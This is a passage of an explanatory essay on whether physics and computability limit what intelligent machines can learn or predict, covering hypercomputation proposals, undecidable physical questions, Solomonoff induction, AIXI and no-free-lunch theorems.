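A computationally irreducible process can still be tractable. Finding the nth cell of rule 30 takes at most about n² operations, which is polynomial, and a million steps would take about eight minutes. For this reason, Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that cellular automata are "right on the boundary" of his conjecture. A classical computer can model most of them efficiently by running them forwards. He is less sure about chaotic systems.

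To run the rule forwards, someone must already know the rule and the starting row, whereas Hassabis's conjecture says that a program could discover them. Wolfram proposed using the middle column of rule 30 as a cipher, with the starting row as the key. In 1991, Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed that they could often recover the key from the output far faster than by trying every possibility. This gives Hassabis some support, because it shows that a pattern can look random and still be partly learnable. But other ciphers have withstood much heavier attack, so this isn't true of every pattern.

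If much of nature is irreducible, even a very intelligent machine would have to simulate a process step by step, or wait and see, to learn its outcome. Machines could still be far above the human level, because people can't skip the steps either, and machines carry them out much faster. Wolfram also thinks that irreducible systems contain "pockets" of reducibility. Nobody can follow every molecule in a balloon, for example, but a short formula relates the pressure of the air to its temperature and volume. Hassabis can be read as betting that most of what people want to know about nature lies in such pockets.

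### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei's limits would remain even if nature had no uncomputable or intractable parts. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks in the same way what more intelligence adds when something else is in short supply. He names five things that could hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
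- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than people can today. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about people's lives.
- Laws, ethics and habits slow things down. Clinical trials have to follow rules, and people may not want to change how they live.
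- The laws of physics are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects that greater intelligence will eventually let researchers work around most of these limits. For example, they might replace slow animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish, or build a better particle accelerator to get the missing data. Only the laws of physics would remain absolute limits. He therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would make little difference.

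He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that far more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He points to the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for someone to turn it into a general editing tool. The delay is good evidence that insight was in short supply, but during those years biologists also had to find out by experiment what the system did and how its parts worked.

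Amodei adds that many discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. Extra intelligence can therefore increase the number of new treatments much more than it speeds up any one of them. If a trial has to follow patients for six years, a million AI scientists can't finish it in one year, but they could provide better drugs for many more trials.

He last addressed these limits in November 2026, after Anthropic's shares began trading. He still thinks AI could compress a century of medical progress into a decade. But according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he acknowledged that there are only early results so far and that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time", even if AI speeds them up substantially. Critics think he underestimates the delays. In *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin (2026) reports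 that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and several doctors called his ten-year timeline for curing cancer impossible.

Amodei now puts more emphasis on AI's ability to speed up AI research. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he expected that AI would probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. The difference from medicine is consistent with his own account, because researchers can test a new algorithm on a computer without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover.

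In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people setting the pace. Such limits would hardly be needed if shortages of chips, data or time were sure to slow the process anyway.

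## Does physics contain anything a computer cannot simulate?

If nature contains an uncomputable process, no amount of time, energy or data will let an ordinary computer simulate it. According to the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, no such processes exist. Nobody has proved the thesis, but no experiment counts against it, and a theorem supports it for a large class of machines.

### Gandy's theorem

Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, published the theorem in 1980. Turing had analysed a clerk who writes one symbol at a time, but a machine can change millions of parts at once, and Gandy wanted to know whether that helps. He considered machines that work in separate steps and leave nothing to chance. He also made two assumptions about physics: a machine's parts can't be smaller than some minimum size, and no signal travels faster than light. Copeland and colleagues explain his four principles informally,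 roughly as follows:

1. The machine is always in a definite state, and a fixed rule takes each state to the next.
2. Parts can combine into larger parts, and those into still larger ones, but the number of levels is limited.
3. There are only so many kinds of basic part, though the machine can contain any number of each.
4. What happens to a part in one step depends only on its immediate surroundings, which contain a limited number of other parts.

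The Game of Life satisfies all four principles. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so there are just 2⁹ = 512 possible situations. A Turing machine can store the outcome for each situation and update the grid one cell at a time. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can similarly simulate every machine that satisfies the principles, even if many parts write on the same region at once, so none of these machines is a hypercomputer.

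The fourth principle, which limits the speed of signals, matters most. Without it, part of the machine could detect in a single step whether a 1 appears anywhere on an endless tape. Gandy knew that his theorem did not cover machines in Newton's physics, where rods can be perfectly rigid and messengers can travel at any speed.

The theorem also leaves out much of the real world. Gandy excluded machines with continuously varying quantities. Quantum mechanics fits his principles badly because measurements have random outcomes and entangled particles share a state that we can't describe one particle at a time. A Turing machine can still simulate a quantum computer, but Gandy's theorem doesn't prove this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a machine that satisfied all four principles could still give uncomputable answers if the laws of nature included something uncomputable,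 such as a quantity that changed over time in an uncomputable way.

The other evidence for the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is the success of physics. Physicists test a theory by calculating what it predicts, and they have been able to do this for every well-tested theory. This is good evidence, but the sample is biased because a theory whose predictions nobody could calculate would be hard to test. Robert Geroch and James Hartle argued in 1986 that physicists might have to accept such theories anyway, as mathematicians have accepted unsolvable problems.

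An uncomputable process would also be hard to recognise. Any finite list of measurements matches the output of some program, so data alone could never prove that a process was uncomputable. Cooper (2011), in *Definability in the Real Universe*, says that mathematicians have only two ways to show that a set of numbers of the relevant kind is uncomputable. They can construct the set to be uncomputable, or show that knowing its members would solve a problem already known to be uncomputable, such as the halting problem. Either method is unlikely to work for a set found in nature. The lack of known uncomputable processes is therefore weaker evidence that physics is computable than it would be if such processes were easy to spot.

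### A wave with endlessly fine ripples

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found uncomputable behaviour in one of the most familiar equations in physics, which describes waves such as sound in three-dimensional space. They showed that a wave can start with a computable shape and later have an uncomputable one. The result depends on the difference between a wave's height and its slope. One can design such a wave like this:

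1. Number all programs and run them in turn, a little at a time, so that every program that halts eventually gets to do so.
2. When the kth program halts, look up its number, n. Add a ripple to the wave at a distance of one metre from a central point. The ripple is at most 2⁻ᵏ high, but its slope at that distance is 2⁻ⁿ.
3. The total height is computable. To find it to within 2⁻ᵏ, we need only the first k ripples, because all the later ones together are no higher than that.
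4. The total slope is uncomputable. In binary, its nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. If program 3 halts only after a billion years, its ripple will be extremely low but still steep enough to change the third digit.

The wave then converges on the central point from all directions, and this focusing turns slope into height. Suppose the wave starts at rest and travels at one metre a second, and that its height at distance r is f(r), with slope f′(r). After one second the height at the centre is

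f(1) + f′(1).

The first term is computable and the second isn't, so the sum is uncomputable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether such starting conditions are physically possible. There are good reasons to doubt it. Air consists of molecules, so a sound wave cannot have ripples narrower than the gaps between them. Anyone preparing the wave would also have to run every program first. After any finite time they would have added only finitely many ripples, and the resulting wave would have a computable future.

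Even if the wave existed, an instrument could not measure the uncomputable height at a single point, because a real detector has some width and measures the average height over a small region, which is computable. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the uncomputability also disappears if the starting slope is computable as well as the starting height. So despite Pour-El and Richards's surprising result about the wave equation, a computer can probably simulate every wave that anyone could make or measure.

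The logician Georg Kreisel suggested in 1970 that colliding bodies might carry out an uncomputable calculation. Cooper notes that Kreisel never described the collisions precisely enough for anyone to prove it.

### Infinite computing time near a black hole

A second way to beat a Turing machine is to give an ordinary computer infinite time. In general relativity, clocks in different places can run at different rates, and in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime the difference is unlimited. A computer there can run for ever while someone else receives everything it sends within a finite time. According to classical general relativity, a rotating black hole that lasts for ever would make this possible:

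1. A traveller leaves a computer outside the black hole. It runs some program and will send a signal if the program halts.
2. The traveller falls in. A rotating black hole has a second horizon inside the first, and the traveller reaches it after, say, an hour by their own watch.
3. By then, signals from the computer's whole endless future have had time to arrive. If the traveller has received a signal, the program halts. If not, it never halts.

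In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi argue that general relativity very probably allows a device to compute functions that no Turing machine can. They distinguish between functions computable by a mathematical algorithm, by an idealised device under a chosen physical theory, and by a device that could exist given everything we know about the universe. Their claim is about idealised devices under general relativity. They accept that most functions a Turing machine can compute cannot be computed in the actual universe, which may not last long enough.

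The computer and the traveller both seem to obey Gandy's assumptions, since each works in separate steps and no signal travels faster than light. Copeland and colleagues explain that his theorem does not cover the scheme because Gandy assumed that each state follows from the one immediately before it. The traveller's conclusion that the program never halts follows instead from an endless series of steps without a signal, and that series has no last step.

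Quantum physics makes the scheme much less plausible. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Leron Borsten and Hyungrok Kim point out that black holes evaporate. Radiation at the right temperature could prevent this, but a particle would eventually hit the computer with enough energy to destroy it. Making the computer tougher would greatly extend its expected life, but not for ever. Radiation also builds up at the inner horizon and would probably burn the traveller. The computer would need unlimited memory as well as unlimited time, and the Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy.

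Borsten and Kim derive a more general limit from a case without a black hole. A traveller in an accelerating rocket throws a computer ahead and later catches up with it. Less time passes for the traveller than for the computer, as in the twin paradox, so the computer seems to have worked faster. But quantum field theory predicts that anyone who accelerates feels heat, and that more acceleration means more heat. If the traveller can survive temperatures up to T and the trip takes time τ by the traveller's watch, then

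ln α ≤ πTτ,

where α is the computer's running time divided by the traveller's. This is in physicists' natural units. In ordinary units the right-hand side is πkTτ/ħ, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ the reduced Planck constant.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, πkT/ħ is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ per second, so the limit on α grows by a factor of e about 120 trillion times a second. After one second, the limit has about 54 trillion digits. It is still finite, so the traveller can't use it to solve the halting problem, but it does not rule out an enormous speed-up. At that limit, a search that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the traveller only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds longer for each extra variable.

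In practice, energy sets a much lower limit. An acceleration that produces 300 kelvin is more than a billion trillion times the Earth's gravity. For a trip of a trillionth of a second at that acceleration, the traveller would need roughly the energy in all the ordinary matter in the observable universe to throw a one-kilogram computer fast enough. A gentler trip of 40 years at the Earth's gravitational acceleration would give the computer about 900 million years, but throwing each kilogram would still take the energy in about 460,000 tonnes of matter.

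The bound is also less general than it looks. Borsten and Kim derive it exactly only for flat space, and find similar or stricter limits in several other spacetimes. For example, in a universe where a straight path eventually returns to its starting point, a fast traveller could circle back without accelerating, but would encounter more and more momentum from the quantum vacuum. For black holes, a single plunge could violate the bound, though only by a finite amount. The bound holds there only on average over many plunges, and it relies on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity.

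Borsten and Kim also exclude travellers made purely of information. A person scanned and sent as a light signal would experience no time on the journey, so α would be infinite. This would not solve the halting problem either, because the computer would have run for only a finite time when the signal returned.

### Materials that encode the halting problem

Some questions about a physical system are undecidable even though a computer can simulate the system. The best-known example is whether a material is gapped or gapless. A gapped material has a definite step between its lowest energy and the next, so a small enough disturbance cannot excite it. In a gapless material, the possible energies continue down to the lowest one. The difference strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures.

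In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can always tell from the forces between neighbouring particles whether a material has a gap. Their proof builds the halting problem into an imaginary material, roughly like this:

1. Quantum particles form a flat lattice, and each interacts only with its neighbours. The strength of the interactions encodes a program.
2. The interactions work like the edges of jigsaw pieces. To reach its lowest energy, the lattice has to form a pattern that contains larger and larger squares, without limit.
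3. Along an edge of each square, the lowest-energy state is a record of a Turing machine running the program. Larger squares have room for longer runs.
4. A record in which the machine halts costs a little extra energy. If the program halts, this happens in every large enough square. An infinite lattice has infinitely many of those, so the extra energy grows without limit.
5. The particles can also adopt a simple state that has no records, with a gap above it. If the program halts, the simple state has the lowest energy and the material is gapped. If the program never halts, the records have the lowest energy, and the interactions make the material gapless.

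Any method that could always predict the gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof needs an infinite lattice, and every real piece of material is finite. In principle a computer can calculate all the energy levels of a finite lattice, though this may take far too long. The undecidable question is what happens as the lattice grows. A lattice may look gapless at every size a physicist tests, then become gapped once its squares are large enough for the program to halt. No algorithm can always determine whether this will happen, or at what size. So physicists can't always extrapolate safely from small samples to large ones, however good their measurements are.

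Cubitt's material is also highly artificial. Its particles need a huge number of internal states, whereas an electron's spin has two. The interactions must have exactly the right strength, because a tiny change can encode a different program. Cubitt and his colleagues said in 2015 that they didn't know whether the result extended to more natural materials. A version published in 2020 needs only a single line of particles, but the line must still be infinitely long.

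Other questions about quantum systems are undecidable for similar reasons. Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin showed in 2012 that no program can always decide whether a repeated quantum measurement has any sequence of results that can never occur. The same question is decidable for classical measurements. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved in 2021 that no program can always tell whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. All these questions involve either infinitely many particles or unlimited time. They are a problem for the Total thesis but not for the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, because a computer can simulate any finite part of these systems for any finite time.

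### Fluid computers and infinite speeds

A flowing liquid can in theory act as a Turing machine. One method encodes the contents of the tape in the position of a speck in the fluid. The digits of one coordinate represent the symbols to the right of the head, and those of another represent the symbols to the left. Moving the head one square to the right transfers a digit from the first coordinate to the second, so the fluid has to stretch tenfold in one direction and shrink tenfold in the other, much as dough does when a baker stretches it, cuts it and stacks the pieces. Wolpert and Korbel mention a proof that an abstract system of this kind, the generalised shift, is as powerful as any Turing machine.

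Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas proved in 2021 that a steady flow can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, if the fluid has no viscosity and fills a suitably curved three-dimensional space. A speck carried by the flow reaches a certain region if and only if the machine halts. No program can therefore always tell whether a speck will ever get there, although a computer can follow its path for any finite time. The speck's position encodes the machine's tape, so in real water the tape would be very short. A tank one metre wide is about three billion molecules across, which gives a position about nine meaningful digits, and heat keeps disturbing the last few.

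In 2014, Terence Tao suggested that a machine made of fluid might build a smaller, faster copy of itself and pass on its energy. The copy might do the same, and so on, until the speed of the fluid became infinite. Nobody knew then whether this could happen under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a viscous fluid treated as a continuous substance. The question of whether a smooth flow can "blow up" in finite time carried a $1 million prize.

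On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found such a blow-up, and a computer had checked the proof in Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In that solution, a smooth outside force drives the fluid. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that blow-up can happen without one. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both proofs have Lean versions.

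These proofs use motion on ever smaller scales but don't require a fluid computer. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) described how Alpöge and Buckmaster had made a fluid without viscosity blow up under a smooth force. Large-scale motion amplifies tiny ripples exponentially until they dominate the flow, and the ripples then amplify still smaller ones. For the Navier–Stokes equations without a force, Alpöge and Buckmaster first used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats a pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

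Suppose that each repetition is half the size of the last. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, it is then twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first repetition takes one second, they all take

1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds.

Infinitely many repetitions therefore fit into a finite time, like the steps of an accelerating Turing machine.

Real water could not do this indefinitely. A swirl one centimetre across, moving at one centimetre a second, would reach about 1,300 metres a second after 17 halvings, close to the speed of sound in water. The equations assume that the fluid does not compress, but at that speed it would. After eight more halvings, the swirl would be as small as a molecule, and the water could no longer be treated as continuous. So the proofs show that the Navier–Stokes equations can stop describing a real fluid even if the flow starts out perfectly smooth,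 not that any real fluid reaches infinite speed.

A blow-up is not an uncomputable process either. The flow is smooth until the blow-up, so a computer can calculate it to any accuracy by using finer and finer grids. At the moment of blow-up the speed is infinite, and the equations no longer describe a smooth flow for a computer to approximate. It might be undecidable whether a given flow will ever blow up, but the 2026 proofs do not address this.

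Newton's law of gravity has a similar defect. Cooper cites the mathematicians Donald Saari and Jeff Xia, who describe how five bodies attracting one another can fly off to infinity in finite time. This requires bodies with no size, which can get arbitrarily close together, and unlimited speeds. Real planets would collide if they got too close, and they can't travel faster than light.

### Can undecidability prove that the universe is not a simulation?

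Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, use results like these to argue that no computer could simulate the universe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A complete theory of physics would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms from which everything else follows by calculation, even space and time.
2. The theory would have to be consistent and contain arithmetic.
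3. By Gödel's theorem, some truths that the theory can express are therefore unprovable in it. By related theorems of Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin, it cannot define truth for its own statements, and some facts are too complex for it to prove.
4. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. The undecidability of the spectral gap is further evidence.
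5. Every fact must have an explanation, so reality must rest on something that no algorithm can supply. Faizal and colleagues represent this by adding an uncomputable list of truths to the axioms, and they say that nature itself contains it.
6. Any simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out.
7. So the universe is not a simulation.

The first two steps are reasonable assumptions about a future theory, and Gödel's theorem does apply to such a theory. The main mistake is to infer limits on what a process can do from limits on what a theory can prove. Evan Redden makes this objection in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment from December 2025, using the Game of Life as an example. No program can decide, for every pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. But a computer only has to check a cell and its neighbours to work out the cell's next state, so it can run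 the game without answering the undecidable question. Any laptop can run the Game of Life, yet the argument of Faizal and colleagues, if sound, would also show that this is impossible.

For their argument to work, Faizal and colleagues need a natural process that depends on an answer no algorithm can compute. They say that gravity may cause quantum states to collapse in an uncomputable way, and they cite Lucas and Penrose for the view that people can grasp truths beyond any algorithm. But they provide no experiment in which this happens. The spectral gap doesn't help, because a material's behavior does not depend on whether an infinite version of it would have a gap.

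Step 4 is also weak. Gödel's theorem guarantees an unprovable truth about whole numbers, but it does not show that any fact about a black hole is unprovable. Chaitin showed that a theory cannot prove that particular numbers are more complex than a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues misstate this result as proof that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. If x stands for a random number with a billion digits, "x = x" is extremely complex but very easy to prove.

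A proof that physics is uncomputable would rule out the possibility that the universe is a simulation running on a Turing machine, but it could still be one running on a hypercomputer, if hypercomputers are possible.

Redden's reply has a small flaw. Redden uses the Church–Turing thesis to explain why nobody has shown that a hypercomputer can exist, but that thesis is about what a clerk can compute by following rules and doesn't rule out any physical device. The main objection doesn't depend on this explanation. The objection shows only that this argument against the universe being a simulation fails, so it leaves open whether the universe is one.

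### Could a brain use an uncomputable process?

The results in this section threaten different theses, and each runs into an obstacle in the real world:

| Result | What it would threaten | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pour-El and Richards's wave | Deutsch–Wolfram thesis | Needs endlessly fine ripples |
| Computer outside a black hole | Deutsch–Wolfram thesis | Needs a computer that never fails or runs out of memory, and a traveller who survives |
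| Very large but finite relativistic speed-up | Extended thesis, if only the traveller's time counts | Needs enormous amounts of energy |
| Spectral gap | Total thesis | Needs an infinite lattice and exact interactions |
| Fluid Turing machine | Total thesis | Needs unlimited precision |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | None so far | The equations stop describing the fluid first |

None of these obstacles is easier to overcome in a brain. Copeland and colleagues suggest that the spectral gap result might make Penrose's view of the brain compatible with existing quantum mechanics. But the result applies to infinite lattices, and a brain is finite. At most, it suggests that some general questions about brains might be undecidable, not that a computer couldn't simulate a brain.

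Copeland and colleagues report that Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that quantum mechanics might prevent a computer from simulating a brain. Quantum theory as physicists now use it does not support this worry, because it adds only chance to computable rules.

In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an artificial neural network could compute functions that no Turing machine can, if the strengths of its connections were exact real numbers. The digits of a single connection strength could then encode the answers to the halting problem. But the signals in a brain are noisy, and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that common kinds of noise make such a network less powerful than a Turing machine.

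It is also hard to see how the answers to the halting problem could have got into the brain. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information, while there are infinitely many answers. If brains do something uncomputable, an unknown law of physics that works in every brain is a more plausible source than a stored number that encodes the answers.

Engineers could probably use such a law too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes uncomputable physical processes as "potentially, machine-operations". Instead of simulating such a process, a machine could contain a part in which it happens, just as a sundial uses the Sun's motion without calculating it. In 1939 Turing described abstract machines of this kind, in which what he called an oracle performs an operation that no Turing machine can. The computer scientist Jon Doyle has suggested a physical version,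 in which one of the machine's basic steps is to let a system such as a molecule settle into equilibrium.

An uncomputable process in the brain would therefore limit what software on ordinary chips could do, but not what machines in general could do. But engineers might need decades to understand the process, or they might find that it works only in living cells and have to grow the parts. Penrose accepts that people might one day build a device that uses the same physics as the brain, though he would not call it a computer.

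## What no program could do even in a fully computable world

Even if the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is true, and a computer can simulate every finite part of the world, including brains, some tasks would still be beyond any program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that greater intelligence would not let a machine compute anything that Turing machines can't. At most, the machine would find faster ways to solve computable problems. Few people need a solution to the halting problem, but learning and prediction are central to intelligence, and the ideal ways of doing both are uncomputable.

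### The best possible predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict the next bit of a sequence, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives shorter programs more weight. For a string of bits x,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p whose output starts with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, M(x) would be the chance that its output started with x. The method gives a next bit of 1 the probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

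For example, suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. A short program that repeats 01 forever fits it. A program that prints these eight bits and then switches to 1s also fits, but it needs extra instructions. If they take up 10 bits, it gets about a thousandth of the shorter program's weight, so the method strongly expects the next bit to be 0.

Solomonoff's method learns fast. If a K-bit program generates the sequence, that program alone contributes 2⁻ᴷ to M, so M never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, however long the sequence gets. M starts at 1 or less and falls by at least half each time the method gives the wrong bit at least as much weight as the right one, so this can happen at most K times. Anyone who always bets on the bit the method gives more weight will therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes on a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, even if the sequence never ends.

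No computer can calculate M exactly, because of the halting problem. A program that has printed nothing so far may be about to print x, or it may run for ever. A computer can estimate M by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate will rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell in general how far below it the estimate still is.

A time limit on the programs makes the calculation finite but not necessarily practical. Hirahara and Nanashima constructed a polynomial-time version that can predict any sequence an unknown program generates within a given time. It relies on a fast method of finding, for typical strings, the length of the shortest program that prints them within a time limit. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed in 2020 that such a method would make secure ciphers with short keys impossible, so most cryptographers doubt that it exists.

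### The ideal agent

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter uses as the upper limit of intelligence, combines Solomonoff's method with planning. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final step m. At step k it chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W,

where W = Σ 2^(−|q|), and this sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions a₁ … aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

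1. Each program q is a possible world, and simpler worlds get more weight. W is the total weight of the worlds that fit both the past and one imagined future.
2. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future.
3. Working back from the last step, AIXI averages over what might happen (each Σ) and picks the best action at each point (each max).
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, and starts again.

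AIXI is uncomputable because W involves the same kind of sum as M. Even if W were known, planning would be infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures. A computable version, AIXItl, is limited to programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, but it needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps to choose each action.

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent also has a weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for passive prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But when AIXI has to act, its performance depends on the language, as Bennett points out in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a bad enough choice of language, AIXI starts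 out assigning such a high probability to disaster if it departs from some fixed routine that it never tries anything else. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the test weights possible worlds using the same language as AIXI.

A machine could fall far short of AIXI and still far surpass people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". If brains are computable, so is everything those experts do, and nothing in the theory of AIXI prevents a program from doing it better. The paper adds that a specialised learning program may even outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to outperform such a program only as the range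 of tasks widens.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Solomonoff's method can learn every computable sequence, but it is itself uncomputable. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable method can learn them all, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

Take any program P that always gives a guess, 0 or 1, for the next bit. Run P before any bits have appeared and write down the opposite of its guess. Give P that bit, and again write down the opposite of its guess. Continue in the same way for ever. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running P and flipping the answers, and P gets every single bit wrong. For simple predictors, the sequences are simple too:

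| What P guesses | The sequence that P never gets right |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 … |
| The more common bit so far (0 if tied) | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| The bit from two places back (0 for the first two) | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 … |

All three sequences are simple enough for a child to continue. A better predictor would learn them, but it would fail on some other computable sequence. The argument also gives another proof that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable. If a program could carry out the method, it would predict every term of some computable sequence wrongly, but the method makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence.

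Random guessing doesn't solve the problem. A program can estimate how likely P is to guess each bit and always choose the less likely one, which keeps P's success rate to about half. In a contest with two choices, though, nobody can guarantee more than half against an opponent who knows their method. The same strategy would work against a person if someone could simulate their brain. To use it against a machine, an opponent needs a copy of the machine's program and enough computing power to keep up with it. A rival company might have both, but weather forecasting involves no such opponent.

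The program that generates the defeating sequence is only slightly longer than P. Legg deduces that a predictor able to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must itself be about n bits long, so there is no short, general method of prediction. A short predictor can still learn many extremely complex sequences. For example, if a random string of a billion bits repeats for ever, the shortest program for the sequence is about a billion bits long, but a very simple predictor can learn it by waiting for the string to repeat.

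Legg also shows that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, for all large n. That probably includes any natural process that people will ever want to predict. But the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which takes about 10⁶⁰ steps in total when n is only 100. So for real machines, lack of time is a much more serious obstacle than uncomputability.

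There is also a limit to what anyone can prove about predictors. Suppose a formal system could prove that a particular program learns every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits. A short search program could go through the system's proofs until it found that one, then print the predictor. The search program would be a short description of the predictor, but we have just seen that such a predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits. So a consistent system contains no such proof. Legg estimates that these proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits and concludes that the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. Machine learning already works this way. A machine that designed its own successors would also have to test them, because it could not prove that they were very general predictors.

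Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no program can decide, for every possible machine, whether the machine will harm people, because such a program could solve the halting problem. Fox finds that the standard theorem behind such arguments does not cover traits like harmfulness in general, so it may be possible to decide some of them. In any case, engineers can try to build a machine whose behaviour is easy to check, rather than assess every possible machine.

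### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the best-known of the no-free-lunch theorems, which say that no learning method is better than any other when we average over all possible problems. For example, three bits can form eight inputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them "yes" or "no". Suppose a program has seen the labels of six inputs. Four labellings fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the other two inputs. If all four are equally likely, guesses about the two unseen labels will be half right on average, whether they come from careful statistics or coin tosses.

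The theorem depends on treating every labelling as equally likely, and a typical labelling is almost pure noise, with no pattern worth learning. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million inputs and so 2^1,048,576 labellings, of which fewer than one in 2^48,000 has a program shorter than a million bits. Real problems do have patterns. In photographs, neighbouring points usually have similar colours, and a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. Convolutional networks, which build in assumptions like these, learn to recognise images far more easily than a method without them. Engineers call such assumptions an inductive bias, and Solomonoff's method has one too, since it favours short programs.

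So the theorem shows that a learner needs a bias that suits its world, and that no amount of intelligence can replace that bias. It gives no reason to think that human biases are the best ones. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related point about claims of general intelligence in machines. If tasks can come up with any frequency, a machine's guaranteed performance is only its performance on its worst task, because that task might be the only one that comes up. Anyone who calls a machine "general" therefore has to say which mix of tasks they mean. The same applies to calling people general, since they would do very badly if every task were timed long division.

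### What NP-hardness rules out

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no program solves an NP-hard problem quickly, exactly and in every case. Dropping any one of these requirements may make the problem manageable.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Mathematicians have still found the shortest route for one list of that size, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Programs have also solved satisfiability problems that arise in planning, with more than a million variables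 and 140 million clauses, because real-life problems tend to have structure that a program can use.

Approximation does not always help, though. If each clause of a formula involves three different variables, random values will satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even for formulas where some values satisfy every clause. Some real problems also lack helpful structure. People design ciphers, for example, to have none.

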